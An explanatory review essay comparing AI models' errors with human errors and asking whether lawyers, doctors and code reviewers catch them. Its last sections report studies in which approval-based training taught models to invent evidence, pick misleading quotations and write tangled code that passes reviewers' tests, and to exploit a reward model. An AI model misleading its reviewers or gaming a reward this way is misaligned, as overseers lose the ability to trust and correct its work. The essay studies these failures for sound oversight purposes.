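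In unpublished data, 60% of people accepted that conclusion. It is wrong, because John could have a queen, Mary a jack and Sally a king. Both statements would then be true even though Mary has no ace.

According to the erotetic theory of reasoning, people make this mistake because they treat the first statement as a question with two possible answers. Sally's king seems to match the answer that mentions a king, so they discard the other too early. They can correct the mistake if they stop to ask whether John might have the queen after all.

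Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors*, used software based on this theory to generate 383 problems that should each provoke a particular fallacy. They set the problems in invented scenes, such as an alchemist's laboratory, so that models were unlikely to have seen them before. They then asked 38 models what, if anything, followed. For each model they calculated:

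fallacy rate = wrong answers that the theory predicts ÷ all wrong answers

One study ranked language models by their scores on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. As scores rose, a larger share of the models' errors tended to be ones that a theory of reasoning predicts people will make (rank correlation 0.36, p = 0.0265). The models gave a logically correct answer 40.6% of the time on average. Accuracy had almost no correlation with Arena score (0.004), so stronger models were wrong about as often as weaker ones on these problems.

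Reversing the order of the premises does not change what logically follows from them, but it often stops people from committing the fallacy. It had a similar effect on most of the models. With the order reversed, GPT-4.5 correctly answered 68% of the problems where it had committed a fallacy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50% and Gemma 3 27B 20%.

The study's correlation is moderate and leaves most of the variation between models unexplained. It also concerns only the share of a model's errors that are fallacies. Richardson and colleagues found no significant relationship between a model's strength and how often it committed fallacies overall. They compared the models with the theory's predictions, not with people's answers to the same 383 problems. The newest models date from spring 2025, and those that reason before answering were limited to 2,400 tokens of reasoning. Richardson and colleagues also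 suggest a more mundane explanation for the trend, that developers may train stronger models on more examples of human reasoning, including fallacies.

Even if the trend is real, it does not help reviewers much, because people do not easily recognise a fallacy that most of them share. They are good at noticing a misspelt name, but most do not notice what is wrong with the card argument. If a memo contained a similar argument and reviewers accepted it as often as people accepted the card argument, they would detect the error 40% of the time. Reviewers might do better than that because they are looking for faults.

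Tests of newer models give mixed results. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, describes some errors that people would avoid and others that copy human biases. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) repeated classic tests of human bias on the latest commercial models and did not find the errors that earlier studies had reported. But those tests are famous, so the models may have learned the answers. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports a subtler human inconsistency in two leading models. People use background statistics correctly themselves, but disapprove of others who do so when the result conflicts with the norm of appearing egalitarian.

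*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared people's errors with those of recent reasoning models on ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The data came from more than 1,700 people and four configurations of open-weight models.

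For each wrong answer, a language model proposed small edits to a program for the correct rule, and a computer checked whether the edited program produced the same wrong grid. This method reproduced about half of the wrong answers from both people and models. In both groups, the reconstructed rules were often too simple or fitted only some of the examples. On one set of puzzles, the programs that reproduced people's errors were 19% shorter than the correct ones. When LeGris and colleagues applied the method to right answers, the programs were only 5% shorter, so the method does not account for most of the shortening. But it finds only errors that are a few edits away from the correct rule, and the errors it could not reproduce may be much less alike between people and models.

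Models also make mistakes that doctors would recognise. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) checked the reasoning of 17 models against a list of errors adapted from research on human clinicians, and found errors in 89 of 1,008 cases. The most common were ending a search too soon, settling on a diagnosis too early and clinging to a first impression. Invented information was rare. A list based on human errors will tend to pick up humanlike mistakes, so this is weak evidence that the models made no stranger kinds of mistakes.

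The missing lease amendment is an error of this kind. The model finds a lease and stops searching, as a hurried associate might. A partner who has seen associates do this will ask whether the client signed anything later, and that question works equally well for checking a model's memo. The similarity helps the partner catch the error, but only because the partner asks the question every time.

A model can also make the same mistake as a person without showing the signs of trouble that a person would. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) compared records of how people and models reasoned. People devoted 25% of their reasoning to monitoring and directing their own thinking when they reached a wrong answer, compared with 17% when they reached a right one, and their failed reasoning was less coherent. Models showed no significant difference in self-monitoring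 between right and wrong answers. A partner may notice that something is wrong from an associate's muddled notes, but a model's reasoning is less likely to provide that warning.

### Errors on easy tasks

If models failed only on tasks that people find hard, reviewers could save time by skipping the easy ones. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Lexin Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the GPT (up to GPT-4), Llama and BLOOM model families. The tasks were sums, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting data. The researchers graded difficulty with measures that matched people's expectations, such as the number of digits to carry in a sum. They sorted responses into right answers, wrong answers and avoidance, which included refusals and text that did not answer the question.

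Larger models, and models trained to follow instructions, gave more right answers. They were more likely to fail on tasks that people find harder than on easier ones, but they were almost never fully reliable, even on easy tasks. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on tasks of medium or high difficulty, and no Llama model got 60% of the easiest tasks right, after allowing for guessing on the science questions. The main exception was GPT-4, which answered science questions nearly perfectly up to medium difficulty.

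The newer models avoided questions far less often, but wrong answers replaced much of that avoidance. The untrained models often wrote something that could not count as an answer, so most of the early avoidance was not caution. The newer models did not avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones.

In a separate experiment, people judged whether the models' answers were right. They often accepted wrong answers, even on tasks they recognized as difficult. Model and reviewer together were safe only for easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check. Most participants were not experts, so the results do not show how well a lawyer would check a legal memo.

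These models are now more than three years old, and the study left out models that use tools or reason at length. Lexin Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of the same problems in o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Because they chose the examples, the collection shows that the problems still exist in these newer models, but not how common they are.

Models had become less likely to decline questions they couldn't answer, but this has turned out to be reversible, since Gemini 4 Carbon often leaves factual questions unanswered instead of guessing. Errors can also become concentrated in harder questions as models improve. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026) found nearly perfect accuracy overall, with the remaining errors concentrated in questions about changing scientific knowledge and questions that required calculating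 how new evidence alters a probability. Many people find such calculations hard too. A reviewer of similar material could focus on those topics, although a patient's case is much messier than a multiple-choice question.

### Systematic and random errors

A reviewer who sees the same error often enough learns to look for it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is consistent in this way. They put each question to a model at least 30 times. If the model always chooses the same wrong answer, its error is systematic, which statisticians call bias. If its answers vary from one attempt to the next, the error is at least partly random, which they call variance. The total splits into two parts:

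error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It is zero if the model always makes the same mistake and one if all of its error is random.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors became. Longer attempts had a larger random share even when the question was the same, so the pattern was not only because harder questions take longer. These longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

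As the Qwen3 models grew, the random share of their error fell on easy general-knowledge questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the results were noisy. Total error fell at every level of difficulty. When total error falls, the random share can rise even if random error also falls. For example, if an older model's error is 10 points systematic and 10 random, and a newer model's is 2 and 6, the random share rises from 50% to 75%.

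The two kinds of error call for different checks. Suppose a model gets the notice date wrong in ten memos out of 100:

- If the errors all involve the ten leases that began in the middle of a month, a lawyer who has learned this can find every error by checking ten memos.
- If every memo has an independent 10% chance of a wrong date each time the model runs, past errors give no clue about where the next will be. But the lawyer can run the model twice. In about 18 memos one date will be right and the other wrong, so the lawyer can check those. In about one more, both dates will be wrong, and the lawyer will miss the error only if the two dates match.
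- If the model makes the same mistake on every run, but in ten leases with nothing obvious in common, neither experience nor repetition helps. Both runs agree and all ten errors get through.

The last case matters because Hägele and colleagues define a systematic error as one that recurs when the model gets the same question again. Across different questions, such errors need not follow a pattern that a person could learn. Their measure shows when repeating a question would help, but not how quickly a reviewer would learn from experience.

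Researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question. The random part of the error was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while the systematic part did not change. Averaging is often impractical for an agent that sends emails or deletes files, because nobody can undo the first attempt.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails on complex tasks, the failures are more likely to look like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They did not establish why longer reasoning makes errors more random, and the models they tested are from 2025. If the pattern holds for current models, a reviewer's experience with a model will be least useful on long, difficult jobs, which are also the most expensive to run twice.

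Random failure can also mislead someone who tries a tool only once before adopting it. *Beyond accuracy: evaluating the reliability of large language models for medical assessment* (2026) ran 12 models three times each on an assessment task. Several were flawless on one run and failed completely on another. A hospital or university that had tested one of these models only on its flawless run would have ranked it among the best.

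### Whether AI mistakes need new kinds of checking

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that existing methods of catching mistakes will not be enough for AI. They point out that society has built many safeguards around the ways people fail. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make errors when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff write on the limb that needs surgery and count the instruments afterwards.

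These safeguards work because people can usually guess when and where other people will go wrong. People tend to make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge, and they make more when they are tired. Someone who makes mistakes in calculus is also likely to say "I don't know" when asked about it. Schneier and Sanders argue that language models' errors are spread more evenly across subjects and are stated with full confidence. A model might correctly explain what makes a product profitable and then make a basic error about what money is.

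The essay relies on examples, and the measurements support only part of it. Its claim that errors seem random is too strong, because how hard people find a task predicted errors in nearly all of Lexin Zhou and colleagues' tests, and the medical genetics errors were concentrated in a few topics. Its claim about confidence is also too strong for models whose internal scores separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, though people who read only the text get little of that information. Its best-supported point is that models can fail on things a competent person would never get wrong, which Lexin Zhou and colleagues confirmed for models up to GPT-4.

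Schneier and Sanders themselves list several ways models resemble people. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, just as it can change people's answers in opinion polls. Models favour familiar names, and some retrieve information from the beginning and end of a long document better than from the middle. They propose training models to make more humanlike mistakes and inventing checks suited to machines, such as asking the same question repeatedly in different words. Hackaday's *ai mistakes are different and thats a problem* (2025) endorsed the argument, adding that people may be less prepared for AI mistakes than they realise.

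There is good reason to doubt that humanlike mistakes are the right goal. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* that calculators are very unlike people, yet everyone relies on them because their abilities and limits are clear. Reviewers need a pattern of errors that is easy to learn, whether or not a person would make the same errors. A model that always failed on leases written before 1990 would be easier to supervise than one that failed as unpredictably as a tired associate.

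Anthis and colleagues tested how people respond to errors on easy tasks. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The table compares their average bids with the expected reward if the tool kept succeeding at the rate they had seen.

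| Failures in ten attempts | Average bid | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

More failures lowered the bids, but by much less than they lowered the expected reward. The bids may have started low because participants had to write the descriptions themselves and could not be sure of doing it well.

People bid an average of 23 cents after seeing failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after seeing failures on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among those who saw five easy failures, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid about 9 cents less than the others. In a survey, easy failures lowered people's expectations of AI more than hard ones did, even though this barely affected what they would pay.

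Anthis and colleagues suggest that both patterns were easy to notice, so participants could form a clear idea of what the tool could do. They expect people to rely less on a tool whose failures depend on something obscure, such as unusual characters in a label, and propose testing this. The experiment measured participants' willingness to use a tool, not their ability to find its errors. If lawyers respond the same way, they will not become much more suspicious of a model's harder work after it misspells a client's name, even though a person who made that mistake might have been careless elsewhere too.

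## Whether existing review practice catches model errors

A partner reviewing an associate's memo relies on more than the text. The partner knows which mistakes associates tend to make, notices signs of haste, and remembers how reliable this associate has been. The partner can also ask how the associate reached a conclusion, or pass the memo to a colleague who had no part in writing it. Reviewers at hospitals, scientific journals and software companies do much the same. These habits developed around human work, and reviewers learn much less from some of them when they check a model's work.

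### What reviewers rely on

Typing errors and muddled paragraphs are useful warnings of worse mistakes because haste causes both. Suppose 20% of associates' memos contain a serious error, and half of those memos look careless, compared with 10% of the sound ones. A careless-looking memo then has a 56% chance of containing a serious error, and a tidy one has a 12% chance. If a model also makes serious errors in 20% of its memos but writes all of them tidily, each tidy memo has a 20% chance of containing one. A partner who reads the model's memos as lightly as associates' tidy ones will miss serious errors more often.

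Reviewers also can't easily tell from the prose that a model wrote it. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of research on this question, describes a test in which university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human-written ones, only slightly better than guessing. Unless someone tells the partner which memos came from a model, they won't know when to distrust a tidy one.

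An author's track record is also harder to use when the author is a model, because models differ and developers keep replacing them. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed code changes by five AI agents and by people for 90 days after software projects accepted them. The projects undid 6.1% of the changes by OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% of those by people and 14.5% of those by an agent called Devin. Users decide which tasks to give each agent, so these figures do not rank the agents by skill. But a reviewer who treated all AI code as the work of one author would trust Devin too much or Codex too little. The changes date from before August 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to current versions of the agents.

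If a law partner asks an associate whether the client signed any amendments, the associate can remember whether they looked. A model will also answer, but it may repeat its mistake, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did when testers questioned its false claims. Code reviewers seem to use comments on an agent's work partly to give instructions. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 26% of people's comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent, compared with 1.6% on human-written changes.

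Discussion may also achieve less when an agent wrote the change. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that each extra reviewer comment was associated with 2.7% higher odds of acceptance for human-written changes and 2.8% lower odds for agent-written ones. One explanation, which the study did not test, is that people resolve problems through discussion, whereas a long discussion of an agent's work is a sign that the work has serious problems.

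An independent second reader helps because they don't share the author's assumptions, but it can be unclear who is independent when an agent wrote the code. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the developer who assigned the task to the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written changes. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. That developer didn't write the code, so they might count as a second reader, but they also chose the task and probably want it finished. Whether agent-written changes appear to get more or less independent review than human-written ones depends on whether researchers count this developer as independent.

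### Mistakes the reviewer would also make

Humanlike errors should help review most by letting the partner use their knowledge of typical mistakes. People can name a familiar mistake, warn new staff about it and put it on a checklist. But a reviewer who is prone to the same mistake may accept it.

Suppose a lease counts the notice period from the day the landlord receives the notice. In ten memos, the model counts from the day the tenant posts it. The reviewing lawyer would make the same mistake 60% of the time, and in those cases sees nothing wrong. In the other 40%, the lawyer knows the rule and catches the error 90% of the time, so the detection rate is 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%. In ten other memos, the model gives the notice date as 31 June. No lawyer would write that, and the reviewer catches it 95% of the time.

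The firm then adds an instruction to its reviewers' checklist to count from the day of receipt, which raises the detection rate for the first error to 90%. Nobody thinks to add an instruction about 31 June, a date that does not exist.

| Error, in ten memos each | Missed without the checklist | Missed with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Counts from the day of posting | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| Gives the date as 31 June | 0.5 | 0.5 |

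Before the firm changes its checklist, the familiar error gets through almost 13 times as often as the strange one. Afterwards the difference is small. Humanlike errors are therefore an advantage to reviewers mainly when their profession has already recognised the mistake and built a check for it. Richardson and colleagues found that human fallacies make up a larger share of stronger models' errors, but this should not reassure a reviewer who has no such check.

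An unusual error is easier for reviewers to catch only if it looks unusual. If the model invented an exception to the notice clause and described it in ordinary legal language, no reviewer's checklist would cover the error and nothing in the wording would draw attention to it.

### Mistakes by people and models on the same work

The largest direct comparisons of human and AI work are in programming. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) uses about 507,000 functions (small, self-contained pieces of a program) from public Python and Java projects. Three models each wrote their own version of every function from a written description. Checking tools then searched the human and AI versions for suspicious patterns without running them.

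In Java code written by people, the tools mostly flagged tangled logic, wasteful loops and overly broad error handling, which are typical of large programs that have grown over many years. In the models' code, they more often flagged leftover debugging messages and inputs that a function accepts but never uses. One model, Qwen, left about 213,000 unused inputs in its Python functions, compared with about 27,000 in the human versions. A reviewer who learned on human code might not look for unused inputs, but a tool can find them in moments, so this difference adds little work for reviewers.

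Missing code is a bigger problem. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) added C to the comparison and found that the models' functions had roughly half as many lines as people's. They think the models left out error handling, unusual cases and input checks. A reviewer has to notice what is missing from code that otherwise looks complete.

The models' code had more security warnings than human code in Python and Java. In C, however, the tools found more serious security flaws in the human code than in any model's, mostly places where a program could write past the end of the memory reserved for it.

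The models in these comparisons were small or old, and included GPT-3.5. Improta and colleagues also gave 600 of the tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026.

| | Human code | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| General defects flagged, all tasks | 947 | 933 |
| Functions with a security warning | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| Python functions with a serious security warning | 1.5% | 7.5% |

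Opus 4.8's Python and Java functions were almost as long as people's and had similar types of general defects. Experience reviewing human code should therefore be more useful with this model than with the older ones, although reviewers would need to check Python security more closely. The older models had done badly on these tasks, so the defect rates are higher than in ordinary work. The tools also don't detect when a function fails to do what its description specifies, which is the error a customer would notice first.

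A study at Meta compares people and models on work much closer to the lease memo (Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk*). The study's system, HUMBR, explains legislation to the company's engineers. Four models write four drafts each, and HUMBR picks the draft most similar to the others, or flags the question as ambiguous if the drafts disagree too much.

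Two legal experts compared HUMBR's drafts with drafts that lawyers had written without AI, without knowing which were which. Fang and colleagues kept only the cases on which both experts agreed. HUMBR won 30 of 37 comparisons. The table shows how often the experts found the main faults.

| Experts' verdict | Lawyers' drafts | HUMBR's drafts |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 28.0% | 44.5% |
| Misses key sections | 28.0% | 0.8% |
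| Contradicts the source | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| Uncited references | 12.4% | 25.2% |

Many of the uncited references were numbers that the models had derived from the legislation but that did not appear in its text. Reviewers of HUMBR's drafts would do better to trace each number back to the source than to concentrate on what is missing, as someone used to reviewing lawyers' drafts would.

The difference in missing sections is partly an artefact of the test. Lawyers usually define a term once and then rely on it, while HUMBR repeated its definitions every time. The experts saw isolated passages, so they treated the absent definitions as gaps. The difference in contradictions may be chance, because the percentages are consistent with nine contradictions among 193 verdicts on the lawyers' drafts and three among 119 on HUMBR's. Meta also built the system it was testing. A single draft from a single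 model would probably contain more errors than one chosen from sixteen.

In medicine, models leave out things that a doctor would include. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes research on 146,000 online conversations between patients and their primary care doctors. The researchers compared real replies with drafts from six models. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports that the drafts often ran too long, contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details and skipped follow-up questions. A doctor can correct wrong details by reading the draft line by line, but has to think about the patient's message afresh to notice a missing question.

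### How professionals respond to model output

Knowing a model's likely mistakes helps reviewers little if they defer to the model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on medical reasoning, describes a trial in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

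| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the product gave them a wrong suggestion. They accepted its mistakes partly because it had done well on the previous ten cases.

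The table has no figures for radiologists working alone, so part of the fall could reflect how much the right suggestions helped. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated trial with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made people less accurate than they were without advice. Correct advice made accurate decisions much more likely. Neither result establishes how doctors would treat a language model's written draft. The mammogram suggestions were ratings, and the review that describes them found no study that directly tested whether fluent writing makes people defer more.

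*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live pilots, clinicians used few of the AI-drafted messages and edited nearly all of those before sending them. This editing rate doesn't measure how often clinicians catch errors, because a doctor who shortens a draft and softens its tone may still leave a wrong dose in place.

Programmers spend longer looking at code when they think a model wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files with planted faults. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to an invented AI tool and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% where the code was complex, but did not scan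 them more thoroughly.

Fourteen participants also used the prompt. Some checked the code against it as a statement of what the author wanted, which partly makes up for having no author to question. Khojah and colleagues did not measure how many of the planted faults participants found. They cite earlier research in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs, so the labels may have helped.

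In real projects, an AI label appears to make reviewers stricter. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compared changes within the same projects. Reviewers accepted disclosed agent changes at a rate 10.4 percentage points below that of human-written changes, but the gap was 4.0 points for undisclosed agent changes. Developers who disclose their use of agents may submit different kinds of work, so the label might not be the whole cause. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that reviewers were more cautious about agents' changes in security work, where mistakes are dangerous. The acceptance rate for agents' changes was 17.7 points below people's in security work, compared with 6.2 points below in general work.

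This caution seems to wear off. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code, and found that their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Reviewers' experience predicted the rise much better than the calendar date did, which counts against the idea that the agents had simply improved. The agents' changes had not become smaller, and approval of human-written code fell over the same period. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found a smaller rise in approval rate, from 30.5% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.6% in the second.

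Neither study counted the errors that reviewers let through. Reviewers may have stopped looking for them or learned which of their early objections to agents' code were unnecessary. Telling these explanations apart would require planting known errors among the changes and comparing how many each reviewer caught early and late.

Across projects, however, human review of agent-written changes has become more common. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of accepted agent-written changes with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the usual level for human-written changes. Both trends can be real, because a project can require someone to review every change while each reviewer becomes quicker to approve.

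### Which practices to keep and which to change

Review practices that test the work directly transfer best to models. Recalculating a date or comparing a quotation with the lease works equally well whether a tired associate or a model made the mistake. The hospital practice of counting surgical instruments, which Schneier and Sanders mention, would also catch a clamp left behind by a robot. However, reviewers should not treat tidy writing as evidence of accuracy, and they should start a new record of typical errors whenever the firm switches models.

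Code review checklists need new entries for model-written code as well as their existing ones. According to *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026), some earlier researchers found that model-written code shared common mistakes with human code, while others identified ten bug patterns that differ from people's. A software team could keep its existing checklist for the shared mistakes and add the ten patterns, using automatic tools to check for as many as possible. Opus 4.8's more humanlike defects suggest that the list would need revising for newer models.

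The mammogram trial also gives a reason to change the order of work. If the lawyer works out the notice date before opening the memo, the model's answer cannot influence the calculation. This uses up some of the time the model saved, so it makes most sense for the few points where a mistake would be serious. It also fails if the lawyer would make the same mistake as the model. In that case, only the checklist or a second reader can help.

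AI tools can act as second readers, but they may draw attention to the wrong things. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of AI-written review comments. The comments redirected their attention, and the developers found more minor problems but did not find more of the serious ones. They also saved no time.

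Using several different AI readers may catch more errors than using one. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but together the systems found 93, because they often missed different errors. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would also accumulate when systems are combined.

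An AI reader can also notice things that people overlook. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature's family of journals. One scientist noted that only one reviewer, an AI, had questioned a contradiction about a device's protective coating. Finding a contradiction between two distant passages takes patience more than judgement, so it is a sensible job for a machine.

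The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. Human reviewers have the same difficulty noticing missing checks in model-written code and missing questions in replies to patients. A list of what the finished work must contain is likely to help reviewers catch omissions more than another reading would, because it directs them to things that are not on the page. Such a list would include the partner's question about later amendments.

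## Whether each remaining error is harder to detect

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of a model's errors as the model improves. This could happen because the conspicuous errors disappear first, leaving the subtler ones, or because training on human ratings has made the model's wrong answers more convincing.

### Selection and persuasion

Suppose a lawyer reviews 100 memos from an older model and 100 from a newer one, and catches each kind of error equally well in both.

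| Error | Share the lawyer catches | Older model: errors | Older model: missed | Newer model: errors | Newer model: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 90% | 10 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Misread clause | 50% | 6 | 3.0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Overlooked amendment | 10% | 4 | 3.6 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Total | | 20 | 7.6 | 6 | 3.8 |

The lawyer's detection rate falls from 62% to 37%, but the number of missed errors halves. As long as the lawyer's chance of catching each kind of error stays the same and no kind becomes more common, selection cannot increase the number of missed errors in any row.

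Persuasive memos lower the lawyer's chance of catching each kind of error, and this does the most harm when accuracy does not improve. If the newer model's memos were so convincing that the lawyer caught each kind half as often, 4.9 errors would get through, still fewer than the older model's 7.6. If training instead made the older model's 20 errors equally convincing without removing any, the lawyer would miss 13.8.

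Because an overall detection rate cannot separate the two causes, researchers have to compare errors that are alike in other ways, such as errors on questions that both models get wrong.

Training on ratings probably doesn't always teach a model to be persuasive. Suppose raters approve 90% of right answers, 60% of persuasive wrong answers and 30% of clumsy wrong ones. A model is then most likely to win approval by giving the right answer, if it can work it out. If it can't, perhaps because it has never seen a relevant lease amendment, its best option is a persuasive wrong answer, unless raters also reward it for admitting ignorance.

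Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that training an AI agent for human approval concentrates its errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They focus on agents that do safety research, and expect the problem to be worst on tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a model's safety. In most fields, later work exposes such mistakes, but a developer might release a dangerous model before anyone finds the flaw in its safety assessment.

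Bowkis and colleagues expect some errors to be odd as well as hard to see. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how well reviewers detect errors, and they accept that many errors in current AI research are still relatively easy to catch.

### An experiment on training for approval

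The best-known test of persuasion is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on human ratings.) They compared how well people judged a model's answers before and after this training, on two tasks:

- In the reading task, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Reviewers had the passage and three minutes to decide which option was right.
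- In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Reviewers had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could write tests and run them.

The reading reviewers were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The programming reviewers were ten students with experience in Python. Each group judged answers to 250 questions without knowing which version of the model had written them, and earned more for correct judgements.

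Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the reading model, both based on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. One learned from people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of question, and the other from general ratings of chatbots. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests. This reward matched reviewers' verdicts almost as well as reviewers matched one another, because reviewers also tended to write a few simple tests.

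| Training | Reviewers' accuracy before | Reviewers' accuracy after | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific ratings | 57.1% | 41.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general ratings | 59.2% | 51.8% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 68.7% | 54.3% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so selection cannot explain the rise. Reduced effort by reviewers does not explain it either, since they used the full three minutes on both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540).

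Reviewers approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the trained models' answers, but those answers were hardly more likely to be correct. Assuming the error rate did not change, the increases in the table mean that reviewers missed 50% to 62% more errors. Training would have had to cut the error rate by 33% to 38% to offset this.

After training, the reading model was better at inventing evidence and choosing misleading quotations. It also defended the same option throughout, whereas before training it had sometimes switched options midway, which reviewers noticed. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic statistics, and the reviewer cited them as a reason to agree.

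The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer of the mistakes that reviewers looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Reviewers could not follow the logic, so they relied on their own tests, and the faulty programs often passed all of those tests. One program that a reviewer judged correct passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but the reviewer rejected it because it failed the first test they wrote.

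Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. Accuracy improved, and the share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted rose much less than it did with models rewarded for answers that looked right. This suggests that the problem came from rewarding how answers looked, rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

### Criticism and a partial replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that the reading model could rarely have learned to answer correctly. During training, the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model, which scored the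 answers, saw no passage at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it.

When they reran the training with general ratings, the model learned to choose the same option about 98% of the time, whatever the question. They then replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, let the model reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

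They also ran the new model with the original restrictions on what it and the reward model could see. Accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so they concluded that the model was no longer exploiting the reward. But accuracy stayed close to chance. This is roughly the pattern Wen and colleagues described, in which approval rose without an improvement in correctness.

A forum version of the criticism, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes the original team's reply. They write that training software commonly shortens inputs and that many companies cannot afford to train on long documents. They withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source. They also cite earlier debate experiments in which judges could not read the story, though Khan and colleagues' judges could see which quotations were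 genuine.

The criticism is convincing about the reading task. It is weaker for programming, where the code cut off about a third of the problems. Chandna and colleagues would themselves be somewhat surprised if these cutoffs explained most of the effect. They did not repeat the programming experiment, the training with task-specific ratings or any of the human reviews, so nobody knows how well people would detect the repaired model's errors.

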